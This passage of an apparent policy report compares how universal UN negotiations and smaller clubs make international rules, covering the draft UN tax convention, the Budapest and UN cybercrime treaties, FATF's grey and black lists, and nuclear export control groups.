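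No other country walked out. Of the eight others that voted against the 2024 resolution, at least five (Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea) spoke at the August 2026 session. Majority voting probably gave them a reason to stay, since the committee could finish a treaty without them and their companies might still have to pay the resulting taxes abroad. By taking part, they could try to limit those taxes and protect the OECD's existing standards.

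### The first full draft

The committee published a first outline of the convention in October 2025. *Towards a UN Framework Convention on Tax Cooperation* (Hongler, 2025) criticised the outline for being imprecise, overlapping with existing agreements and not explaining how the new institutions would work. The committee received more than 120 written submissions in late 2025 and another 130 in early 2026, according to EY (2026). A full draft followed in July, and delegates went through it article by article at the fifth session, in New York from 3 to 13 August.

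The most detailed account of that session is *UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation (UNFCITC)* (2026) by the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for a strong convention. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said at the outset that the convention should complement the existing rules, not replace them. Kenya answered that countries were meeting because the existing rules were neither inclusive nor fair.

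Winning the 2024 vote let the African Group start the negotiation, but states still disagreed about its purpose. The draft's objectives and principles came directly from the terms of reference. Norway, Mexico and Italy wanted to move them to the preamble, where they would have less legal weight, while India and the African Group insisted on keeping them as articles. The committee's chair advised delegates to stay close to a text that the General Assembly had approved. Italy replied that the Assembly had not approved it by consensus, and Estonia asked why delegates were discussing the text if they could not change it.

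A similar dispute arose over how tax authorities share information and help one another. OECD members wanted the UN convention to recognise existing arrangements, including a widely adopted multilateral convention on such assistance. Kenya objected that many UN members had not helped write those rules. This objection concerns input legitimacy, so showing that the arrangements work would not fully answer it. Kenya would have a stronger case if it could also show that the arrangements serve states that joined later badly.

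### Taxing a company that has no office

Article 5, on the "fair allocation of taxing rights", matters most to the African Group. An African Union delegate called it "the promise at the heart of this convention", according to a United Nations transcript.

Suppose a streaming company in country A sells €20 million of subscriptions a year to customers in country B, where it has no office or staff. A typical tax treaty between the two countries would let B tax the company's business profit only if the company had a lasting physical presence in B. B therefore could not tax this profit, however much the company sold there.

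The United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026), from January, would have recognised B's right to tax part of the profit. It would also have required parties to act on Article 5, "including renegotiation of existing tax agreements that are inconsistent with this article". The July draft dropped that duty, and the African Group wants it back.

| Text | Basis for taxing | What B could expect |
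|---|---|---|
| Earlier wording, with the duty the African Group wants restored | Value creation, markets, revenues or economic activity | A right to part of the tax, and a duty on A to renegotiate their treaty |
| July 2026 draft | Each country's "real economic contribution", with or without a physical presence | Support in principle, but A must only "explore and pursue cooperative approaches" |
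| Swiss and Swedish proposal | "where economic activity occurs and value is created", under existing laws and policies | Little, if activity means staff and offices |

Zambia, speaking for the African Group, argued that Article 5 no longer contained a commitment. Germany welcomed the deletion but still found the article's legal meaning unclear. Britain accepted the case for giving market countries more tax from the largest and most profitable companies, much as the OECD's unfinished reform would, but not for a general right to tax sales. Kenya argued that focusing on economic activity and value creation was the approach that had produced the unfair rules.

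States also disagree about how the treaty should list the grounds for taxing. The July draft joins them with "and", so India worried that a country might have to meet all of them at once. If a company's customers are in country B but its engineers work in country A, B could fail such a test. India therefore prefers "or", and the South Centre's *SC Inputs on Workstream I* (2026) supports the same wording. However, A, B and perhaps a third country that hosts user data could then all claim the same profit. China, Singapore, Denmark and Norway shared this concern, so the disagreement was not simply between rich and developing countries.

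The African Group's wording would give B a treaty obligation to point to, which the July draft does not clearly do, but the gain would be limited. A right to tax "a portion" of a profit does not specify how large the portion is. Brazil would leave the weighing of different grounds to later protocols or other work under the convention. A duty to renegotiate would not require A to agree, so A could comply by negotiating for years.

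### Two ways to tax a service

The services protocol has to be more specific. Delegates from Europe and Africa each offered drafts, but the delegate leading the talks used neither because neither had enough support. Her own text ranks the possible connections between a service and a country, so that only one country counts as the source of the income. Delegates on both sides liked this idea but have not agreed on the ranking. They also seemed to agree that the protocol should cover digital services taxes, which ordinary tax treaties do not cover.

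They disagree about whether to tax gross payments or net profit. If B charges 10% on the streaming company's €20 million of sales, it collects €2 million without needing to know the company's costs. But if those costs are €18 million, the tax equals the company's entire profit. A 30% tax on profit would raise only €0.6 million, and B would have to work out how much of the company's worldwide costs belong to its sales in B. If those costs were €10 million, the profit tax would raise €3 million, more than the gross tax.

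A tax on gross payments suits a small tax office because the customer's bank or another intermediary can often withhold it before the money leaves the country. Many OECD members reject it because it can make low-margin business unprofitable. IISD reports that delegates also disliked the draft's alternative, a tax on "a reasonable allocation of profits". Switzerland and France called it unworkable, and Kenya thought companies could abuse it.

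In the talks on tax disputes, many OECD members want to offer binding arbitration, in which outsiders decide a case that two tax authorities cannot settle. They say the prospect of arbitration makes authorities settle sooner. The African Group opposes arbitration even as an option, because it would let people outside the government decide national tax matters, which some constitutions may not allow. Delegates have not agreed whether any method of handling disputes should be compulsory.

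### In the convention or in a protocol

States can join a framework convention without joining its protocols, so where negotiators put a duty may determine which states it binds. The EU wants a high-level convention with optional protocols. Germany has argued that the draft creates binding obligations without spelling out their content. The complaint is reasonable, since a government should know what it is promising. But if negotiators moved every precise duty into a protocol, countries could join the convention and avoid most of its burdens.

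This dispute continued at the sixth session, which opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December. Delegates have a revised draft, published on 16 November. The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* finds that the draft meets some of the states' demands but leaves several of the most important questions open.

France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and others questioned whether the convention needs a separate article on exchanging tax information, or suggested leaving the matter to a protocol. The African Group, India, Brazil and Pakistan defended the article, according to the Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page with daily updates. At the end of the first week, Ireland repeated the EU's call for optional protocols and added that existing commitments should change only for states that explicitly agree.

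Some proposals for protocols could strengthen the convention rather than weaken it. Nigeria asked for one on harmful tax practices, such as special regimes that draw profit away from other countries. The convention's draft article on these practices does not require countries to end them or avoid new ones, so a protocol could add duties that the convention lacks. The African Group also wants parties to "adopt" measures rather than "explore" them, a change that Mexico, Spain and Switzerland opposed.

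A vague convention can lead to a strict protocol, as it did with ozone, but states can refuse to join the protocol, as the United States did with Kyoto. African governments therefore have good reason to want some firm duties in the convention itself, because the states with the most to lose may not join a later protocol.

The answer also depends on who controls later decisions. The draft provides for a conference of the parties to run the convention. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, wants that conference to decide by simple majority, including on amendments and new protocols. The EU wants broad consensus. Under the South Centre's proposal, a convention that starts with few provisions could be expanded quickly, but states would have to give general consent to majority decisions, which they have seldom done.

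### What the wider forum has changed

The UN talks have changed the agenda. Governments are negotiating treaty articles on wealthy individuals, harmful tax practices and illicit financial flows. All delegates who spoke in August supported having an article on wealthy individuals, but the definition of illicit flows is more contentious. Germany and several others would exclude tax avoidance because it can be legal, while Nigeria argued that "illicit" also covers conduct that breaks social rules.

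Developing countries also have more say than they did in the OECD's technical meetings. African governments proposed the process, helped write its mandate and regularly submit wording as a group. Other states have to answer their objections in open session. Nevertheless, Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) describes the August talks as a procedural gain without a substantive breakthrough.

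Participation is still uneven. The third session, in Nairobi, drew a little over 120 representatives of governments, industry and civil society, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–19 November 2025* (2025). The UN has 193 members, so many governments probably sent nobody. The Economic Commission for Africa has reviewed drafts and helped the African Group coordinate, which lets a few specialists support many delegations. The Commission still had to urge governments to send tax and legal experts to the sixth session.

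Developing countries have the votes, but they have not obtained the text they want. The July draft removed the duty to renegotiate treaties, and Brazil complained that the article on wealthy individuals had lost its specific commitments. The drafters may have judged that a stronger text would win a vote but lose the support of the countries where large companies are based. The committee had not agreed on a final text by early December 2026, and the process has not yet raised any tax revenue. It is too early to call this a failure, since the OECD has worked on its own unfinished reform for much longer.

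### A convention without the United States

The committee has three sessions left in 2027 and must submit the convention and both protocols to the General Assembly that autumn. A majority could adopt them without the United States.

If the streaming company is American and B has a tax treaty with the United States, that treaty would still prevent B from taxing the profit. B could end the treaty, but its own companies and investors would also lose the treaty's protection. But the United States has tax treaties with few African countries, and without one, B can already tax such payments under its own law. A UN protocol could still help by giving many countries the same method, which might make it harder for the United States to retaliate against one of them. It could also encourage the United States to retaliate against all of them, since national digital services taxes have already caused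 friction.

A tax on payments would let B collect money without help from the United States, the company's home country. But B could not require American authorities to share information about the company or help settle a dispute. The company might also pay tax twice on the same profit if the United States gave it no credit for the tax it paid in B.

A convention that included the EU could reach some of this profit anyway, because American companies often sell abroad through subsidiaries in countries such as Ireland. Without the EU, it would cover many countries where multinationals sell but far fewer where they are based, although China and India also have large companies. European governments therefore have considerable influence over a text they could not defeat in a vote, and the African Group would take a risk by using its majority to restore the duty to renegotiate.

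## Cybercrime: one treaty written in Europe and one written at the UN

The UN tax convention is still a draft, so nobody can compare its effects with those of the OECD's rules. States have finished cybercrime treaties in both like-minded and universal forums. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states separate from the EU, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. The UN General Assembly adopted a Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025.

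Both treaties work in much the same way. Each party makes certain acts criminal, such as breaking into a computer system, gives its police the power to secure electronic evidence, and helps other parties with their investigations. Police need this help because a fraudster in one country can defraud people in another using an email account held in a third.

### Joining a treaty that others had written

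The Council of Europe's members drafted the Budapest Convention with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. Any other state needs an invitation to join. According to *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025), the Council of Europe examines the applicant's laws and safeguards, all existing parties must agree, and the Council's Committee of Ministers must approve by a two-thirds majority.

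Brazil objected mainly to how the treaty was drafted. According to EU Cyber Direct, it considered the treaty Western-biased and not inclusive because it had no part in the drafting. But after the Council of Europe invited it to join, Brazil began the process in December 2019 and became a party during the UN talks.

Russia objected to the treaty's content. It was a member of the Council of Europe at the time and helped draft the treaty, but never signed it. It later campaigned against Article 32, which in limited cases lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government. Just Security, an American legal website, calls this objection a pretext and argues that Russia wanted a treaty giving governments control over information. South Africa also helped draft the treaty and signed it, but decided not to ratify it because of concerns about sovereignty.

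India has raised both kinds of objection. It had no part in drafting the Budapest Convention, and some of its officials feared that sharing data with foreign police would infringe its sovereignty. India signed the UN convention in September 2026, but it is unclear which objection mattered more, because India took part in the UN negotiations and the text has an article protecting sovereignty and no equivalent of Budapest's Article 32.

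### The 2019 vote and the voting rule

Russia had lobbied for a UN treaty since at least 2010. A UN expert group on cybercrime, set up as a compromise, never agreed that a treaty was needed, so Russia went to the General Assembly. On 27 December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a drafting committee. The UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019) records that China, India and South Africa voted in favour, the United States and every EU member voted against, and Brazil abstained. Developing countries were divided. Nigeria and Kenya voted yes, for example, while Chile and Colombia voted no.

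In May 2021 the Assembly had to settle how the committee would make decisions. Russia presented a draft that Britain said came from private talks between Russia and the United States, though by then the United States opposed it. Brazil complained that the text was drafted "behind closed doors", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty*. A universal process can therefore draw the same complaint as a forum of like-minded states.

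The Russian draft called for consensus but otherwise relied on the Assembly's own rules, which could have allowed decisions by simple majority. Brazil proposed requiring two-thirds of the votes for any substantive decision made without consensus, and the Assembly agreed by 88 to 42, with 32 abstentions. Russia's supporters had cast 57% of the yes and no votes in 2019, enough for a simple majority but not for the two-thirds Brazil proposed. Caribbean states also won changes to help developing countries take part, including moving some meetings from Vienna to New York.

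The talks ran from 2022 to August 2024. Russia and several other authoritarian states wanted to add offences such as "incitement to subversive activity", which many governments found vague and threatening. The Algerian chair left these out, and in return negotiators agreed to discuss more offences later, in a protocol. At the last session Iran, with Russia's support, forced a series of votes on removing human rights safeguards. Only about twenty states supported each attempt. The General Assembly then adopted the convention without a vote, as UN Geneva's *UN General Assembly adopts milestone cybercrime treaty* (2024) reports.

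### How the two texts compare

| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to adoption | 1997 to 2001, about four years | December 2019 to December 2024, five years |
| Membership | 82 parties, 2 other signatories and 13 states invited to join (June 2026) | 96 signatories and 3 ratifications (December 2026) |
| Offences | Hacking, forgery, fraud, child sexual abuse material, copyright infringement | Mostly the same, without copyright but with grooming of children, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering |
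| Sharing evidence | For any crime | For the treaty's own offences and crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Safeguards | "Adequate protection" of rights, with named human rights treaties; a review of most outside applicants | Protection in line with each state's own obligations, a clause against suppressing rights, and rules on personal data; no review |

The UN process took only about a year longer, although many more states took part and the pandemic delayed its start. But its negotiators could copy a text that had been in use for two decades. The Council of Europe's *Conventions on cybercrime* (2024) finds that the UN draft repeats most of the Budapest Convention and takes much of the rest from earlier UN treaties on organised crime and corruption. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how fast a universal forum could write rules from scratch.

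The Budapest figures come from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, lists 95 signatures of the UN convention by late September, including those of the EU and Palestine. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts one more in December. The United States has not signed the UN convention.

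The signatures only loosely follow the 2019 vote on starting the talks. By the end of September, 44 of the 79 states that had voted in favour had signed the treaty, as had 28 of the 60 that had voted against. Many opponents evidently found the final text acceptable, or at least preferred to be part of the treaty.

But only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the UN convention, which needs 40 parties to take effect. The Budapest Convention also started slowly. It needed only five ratifications but did not enter into force until July 2004.

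### Did the wider forum weaken the safeguards?

Many civil society groups and technology companies have criticized the UN Cybercrime Convention. CEPA's *UN threatens internet freedom privacy and due process* reports that more than 40 governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, including the United States, warned that states could misuse the treaty for repression at home and abroad. The Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* argues that the treaty puts state security above human rights and deliberately leaves important definitions open.

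The wording of the two treaties partly supports this criticism. The Budapest Convention requires each party's law to provide "adequate protection" of rights and refers to specific human rights treaties. Article 24 of the UN convention, as published in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), requires protection in accordance with each state's obligations under international human rights law. A state that has accepted few such obligations therefore commits to less protection. China, for example, is not a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the treaties named in the Budapest text. Under the UN convention, national law also largely determines when a judge must review a police request.

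In other respects the UN text offers more protection. It contains a clause, found in neither the Budapest Convention nor earlier UN crime treaties, that nothing in the treaty permits suppressing free expression or other freedoms. States can refuse to send personal data if doing so would break their data protection laws. They can also refuse a request for evidence if they have good reason to believe its purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions.

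Suppose country A punishes insulting its president with up to five years in prison. That makes the insult a "serious crime" under the convention, so A could ask country B for a critic's emails. B could refuse because the act is legal in B or because the prosecution is political. But if B has a similar law and good relations with A, it may hand over the emails. This might breach the treaty's human rights clauses, but neither government would have a reason to complain.

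The Budapest Convention would allow A to make the same request, since it covers evidence of any crime. Its main advantage is that A would be less likely to belong to it, because applicants are reviewed. A treaty open to all states cannot have this safeguard. The safeguard is incomplete, though, because the Council of Europe's own members do not have to pass the review. Azerbaijan, for example, is a Council member and belongs to the Budapest Convention. *The Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime* (2022), by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, concludes that the Budapest Convention does not strike a proper balance either.

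The UN negotiators weakened some of the wording they copied and added protections elsewhere. The Council of Europe believes that without these minimum safeguards the talks would have failed or produced a much narrower treaty. It also accepts that critics' concerns about misuse are valid. Its judgement carries some weight because it is responsible for the rival treaty, though it has an interest in presenting the UN text as a success for its own model.

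### States the older treaty did not reach

Supporters of the UN convention can reply that the Budapest Convention was never going to include every country. China, India and Russia have not joined it and probably never will, but all three have signed the UN text. The Council of Europe expects parties to the Budapest Convention to use the UN treaty to cooperate with states that cannot join the older one.

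Helping to write a treaty also gives governments an argument for ratifying it at home. The day after Indonesia signed, Agusman and Rosandry (2026), in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, urged it to ratify a treaty it had helped write. They also appealed to output legitimacy, warning that criminal syndicates could otherwise outpace the law.

The first ratifications show how much states can leave out after joining. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* records that Qatar rejected all three articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images as contrary to Islamic law, its national legislation and its values. The Council of Europe had praised the last two as valuable additions to its own text. Vietnam declared that it would carry out the convention on the basis of reciprocity and cooperation agreements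 with other states. Russia also plans to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*.

Russia matters most here because Just Security describes it as the largest source of cybercrime. Suppose a Russian citizen in Moscow robs a Canadian bank online. If both countries ratify the convention, Russia could still refuse to extradite its citizen, but it would have to submit the case to its own prosecutors if Canada asked. That duty is significant, but Canada could do little if the prosecutors dropped the case. The convention lets states opt out of having the International Court of Justice settle disputes, and all three states that have ratified it did so. Just Security expects the treaty to have little effect on Russian cybercrime. Much of the weakest-link problem therefore remains unsolved, since criminal groups can work from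 any country whose police leave them alone.

The UN talks also seem to have helped the older treaty, the Budapest Convention. More than ten states, including Brazil and Nigeria, joined it during the talks. The negotiations probably drew attention to it, though some of these states had started the process of joining earlier.

### Deeper for some states than for others

The UN treaty would change little for most parties to the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe expects those that have also ratified the UN treaties on corruption and organised crime to need no major changes to their laws. They would gain some new offences and rules on confiscating criminals' assets, but none of the faster ways to obtain evidence in Budapest's Second Protocol of 2022, such as asking a service provider in another country directly for a customer's details. The protocol's advantage is still mostly theoretical,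 because only two states had ratified it by December 2025, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

The UN convention requires more of states outside the Budapest system. They must criminalize eleven kinds of conduct, give police the power to search computers and intercept messages, and answer other parties' requests. Many have few extradition and legal assistance treaties, and the convention can serve as the legal basis for both kinds of cooperation. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that many countries' main aim in the talks was wide access to electronic evidence, and that they got it.

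Their written laws may change less than this suggests. CADE reports that about 85% of states have already drawn on the Budapest Convention when drafting national laws. Cooperation is likely to change more, if governments answer one another's requests. In countries with weak courts, however, citizens may have no reliable protection against misuse of the new police powers.

### The next round of offences

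The depth of the UN convention could still change, because the protocol talks have reopened the question of which acts it should cover. Russia has proposed a long list that includes extremism and the criminal use of AI. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before states add anything. The United States calls the talks premature, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. The next meeting is in January 2027.

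If consensus fails, adopting a protocol will take a two-thirds majority of the convention's parties, and each party can then decide whether to join it. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo doubt that Russia can win enough support. But only states that have ratified the convention can vote, and no Western government has ratified it yet. Those that opposed the treaty in 2019 now have a reason to ratify it, since they could then help block the additions they fear.

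## Financial crime lists and export controls: club rules applied to outsiders

Each cybercrime treaty binds only the states that join it, so a government that shelters criminals can stay out. Clubs in two other fields put direct pressure on outsiders. One publicly names countries with weak controls on criminal money, which makes banks wary of them. Others agree on which sensitive technologies their members should not sell freely.

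### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FATF also took on terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, mostly rich countries but also large developing economies such as Brazil, China, India and South Africa.

FATF's 40 recommendations set out which acts governments should make criminal and which checks they should require of banks. For example, a bank must verify who its customers are, understand their business and look more closely at the riskier ones. The recommendations are not legally binding, but most countries outside FATF belong to one of nine regional bodies that have promised to follow them. Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said in a talk at the UCLA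 Burkle Center that powerful states pressed outsiders early on to comply with standards those outsiders had not helped to make.

Reviewers from other governments assess each country's laws and how well they work, and grade its compliance with each FATF recommendation on a four-step scale. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing, and FATF publishes its name if the country does not improve in time.

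FATF keeps two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to correct their weaknesses by agreed deadlines (FATF, 2026). In June 2026 the grey list had 22 countries, including Kenya, Vietnam, Bulgaria and Monaco (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). On 30 October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Monaco, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo and warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

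The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) "blacklist" contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the first two, such as restricting financial dealings, and to require extra checks on business with Myanmar.

### How a listing works through banks

The grey list carries no formal penalty, and FATF does not ask banks for extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries. The pressure comes from banks' fear of their own regulators. In 2021, fines for failing to guard against money laundering came to almost $2 billion. Banks must examine risky customers more closely, but the rules do not define exactly who is risky. A public list of countries gives banks a simple measure they can put into a risk model and defend to a regulator.

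Some regulators want firms to take account of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey list of countries under increased monitoring. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026) encourages firms to consider the list in their risk assessments, even though FATF does not call for enhanced checks on those countries. The US Treasury's financial crime office likewise tells American institutions to consider FATF's position on listed countries, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

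A small bank usually sends money abroad through an account at a larger foreign bank, called a correspondent. For example, a New York bank might earn $40,000 a year from such an account and spend $25,000 on checks. If a listing raises the cost of the checks to $45,000, the account loses money and the bank has reason to close it. An account that earns $2 million would still be profitable after the same increase. Banks in small, poor countries are therefore more likely to lose their correspondent accounts, whatever the actual level of crime there.

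Payments to and from the listed country become slower and more expensive. This hurts exporters, local banks and families who receive money from relatives abroad. Some of them then lobby their government to do what FATF wants. In the Philippines, remittance companies were important advocates of reform. Banks rarely ask for stricter regulation, but in this case stricter rules can get their country off the list.

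The ozone treaty also put pressure on outsiders, but under it, governments restricted trade themselves. FATF leaves restrictions to private banks, so it cannot fully control how severe the punishment is or when it ends.

### Morse's evidence on national laws

In 2001, fewer than ten countries had laws against financing terrorism. About 20 had strong ones in 2009, and more than 100 did by 2015. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that much of this change came from the public lists that FATF began issuing in their present form in 2010.

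After 60 months, almost all listed countries had adopted a strong law, compared with about 25% of unlisted countries. Morse also reports that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt such a law. This probably refers to the rate of adoption at any given time, since 100% is only four times 25%. With a rate eight times as high, about 90% of listed countries would have adopted a law by the time 25% of unlisted countries had.

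FATF lists countries with weak controls, and none of those it later listed had a strong law in 2009. They therefore had more to change, and FATF told them exactly what it wanted. But weak controls alone would not explain why they overtook unlisted countries such as Germany and Brazil, which were slower to adopt comprehensive laws. Morse also found that countries complied fastest where cross-border banking was important to them, as we would expect if financial pressure was the reason. This is good evidence that listing changes laws, though it does not separate the effect of lost business from that of embarrassment or clear instructions.

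### What a listing costs

Estimates of the financial damage vary widely. Morse found that listing reduced banks' inflows from abroad by about 15–16%, but only ten of the countries in that analysis had been listed. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which covers 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, estimates that grey-listing lowers capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. It also summarises a study of international payment messages, which found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments, and several studies that found little or no effect on bank flows.

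The Inter-American Development Bank published a more careful estimate in April. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) compared flows just before and after FATF published its decisions, and separately over a longer period while controlling for many economic conditions. Inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, at most about a third of Kida and Paetzold's estimate. Part of the difference may arise because Lagarda and Verastegui try to isolate the effect of the formal listing, which would leave out any earlier reaction by banks to a bad review.

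Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that results in this field depend on which countries a study includes and how it defines a listing. Large banks also buy detailed information on individual customers, so they may learn little from a warning about a whole country. The average cost of a listing could therefore be smaller than governments believe. But a finance minister who expects serious damage has reason to change the law either way.

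Lagarda and Verastegui find that the fall in inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and that only 40–70% of it reverses after a country leaves the list. Rebuilding a relationship with a correspondent bank takes time and money. According to Morse, Caribbean countries that used to have four or five international banks now have one each, and Vanuatu and Nauru had none for a while. Other banking rules contributed to this decline along with FATF's.

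Many outsiders also reject FATF's right to judge them. When it blacklisted several Caribbean jurisdictions in the early 2000s, the chairman of the Caribbean regional body accused a few powerful states of trying to "usurp the right to dictate standards to the rest of the world". Krisch (2013) quotes this in *From Consent to Consultation* and notes that FATF has since begun consulting the public and given regional bodies a larger role. Most non-members still have little influence over its decisions.

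The standards also apply to countries with little financial crime. A small Pacific state may have better uses for its few lawyers and inspectors. The United States has never been on the list, although leaked financial records have shown that its rules on trusts and property attract hidden money.

### Laws passed and crimes prevented

A law against terrorist financing is useful even before it stops an attack, because it lets prosecutors bring a case and makes it easier for other countries to request extradition. But the number of new laws does not measure how much crime they prevent.

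Morse reports that countries suffer fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after adopting comprehensive laws, but calls this a correlation. A government worried about terrorism may pass the law and also hire more police. Good data on money laundering do not exist because successful launderers leave no record of how much they hid. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise say their results show pressure on formal finance, not a reduction in crime. A fall in recorded payments could even mean some money has moved to channels harder to watch.

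The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies, posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous. FATF's standards call for these firms to identify the real owners. Many did not ask for proper identification, but firms in tax havens asked for it more often than firms in rich countries. This is awkward for FATF's leading members, and it suggests that outside pressure can change practice as well as law, since the tax havens had faced much more of it.

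Other research is less encouraging. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues arguing that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance while imposing real economic costs. A poor country can copy a model law in months, but training investigators and judges to use it takes years. FATF is trying to address this by putting more weight on whether laws work in practice in its current round of reviews, which began in late 2025 and will last almost six years.

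### Groups that restrict sensitive technology

FATF tries to get outsiders to adopt controls, while supplier groups try to keep certain goods from buyers who would misuse them. The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. The group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Similar groups cover missiles, chemical and biological materials, and conventional weapons.

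Members adopt the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, by consensus and apply them through their own export licences. One list covers equipment designed for nuclear use. A country without nuclear weapons must generally accept international inspection of all its nuclear activities before importing these items. The other list covers "dual-use" goods, such as precision machine tools that can make either car parts or parts for enriching uranium. The licensing authority has to judge what the buyer will do with these goods, and it may refuse a hospital or factory that had no military purpose.

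Many developing countries complain that nuclear suppliers' export controls deny them peaceful technology they were promised. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. These countries argue that suppliers added conditions after the treaty was agreed, through a group to which most buyers do not belong.

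Suppliers answer that the treaty makes peaceful use subject to the duty not to spread weapons, and that it forbids nuclear exports without inspections. They also argue that a state may decide what its own companies sell. If each supplier set its own conditions, a buyer refused by one could go to whichever other supplier was least strict. Companies may also sell more readily if they trust that their goods will not end up in a weapons programme.

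The security case for export controls is strong for the most dangerous items, because India's test showed that a promise of peaceful use may not be enough, but it does not justify letting suppliers alone decide which exports to restrict. Their position became harder to defend in 2008, when they exempted India from the full inspection requirement at the United States' urging. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear weapons, yet it got better terms than the rule gave many states that had accepted the treaty's limits. Supporters argued that the exemption would bring more Indian reactors under inspection, but to other countries it suggested that suppliers applied the rules differently depending on which country wanted an exemption.

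### China's 2021 resolution

China took this complaint to the UN General Assembly in 2021. It has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004 but is outside several of the other groups. At the time, it was also facing tighter American controls on technology, which later extended to advanced AI chips. Its resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses urged states not to keep export restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. The resolution also asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

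| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2021 | 75 | 55 | 43 |
| General Assembly, December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |

The United States and EU members voted against the resolution, arguing that existing controls already allow peaceful trade. The Assembly's vote was a clear win for China, but only 40% of UN members voted in favour. Many developing countries abstained or did not vote, so the result was not a mandate from the whole developing world. Some of these countries may have shared the complaint but not wanted to weaken controls or take sides between China and the United States.

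Resolution 76/234 did not oblige any supplier to change a licence. A majority can bring a club's rules into open debate but cannot make its members sell. Buyers therefore have less leverage over export controls than African governments have in the UN tax talks, because states can sometimes tax foreign companies under their own laws.

Export controls also face a weakest-link problem, because a supplier outside the club can sell the goods. A network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan supplied uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia, a country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Authorities intercepted a shipment on its way to Libya in 2003, but by then the network had offered Libya a way around the group's controls for years.

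### Krisch on public goods and consent

Both kinds of club raise the question of whether rules on such problems should still require states' consent. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, examines the argument that they should not. According to this argument, global public goods such as a stable climate benefit even states that contribute nothing, so a consent requirement lets each state refuse and leave others to provide them. Critics of the consent requirement therefore want stronger international institutions that can decide by majority.

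Krisch connects this argument to a growing emphasis on output legitimacy. If a rule solves an urgent problem, its supporters may care less about whether every affected state agreed to it. The pressure on consent should be greatest in weakest-link problems, where every state has to act. But Krisch points out that a smaller group can make the rule and then get the rest to comply through persuasion, money or coercion.

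The 2013 draft tests the argument on competition law, climate change and terrorist financing. Krisch found little increase in treaties made by majority vote or in international bodies with power to legislate, both of which we might expect if consent were giving way. Treaty-making still depended on consent and had, if anything, become more inclusive.

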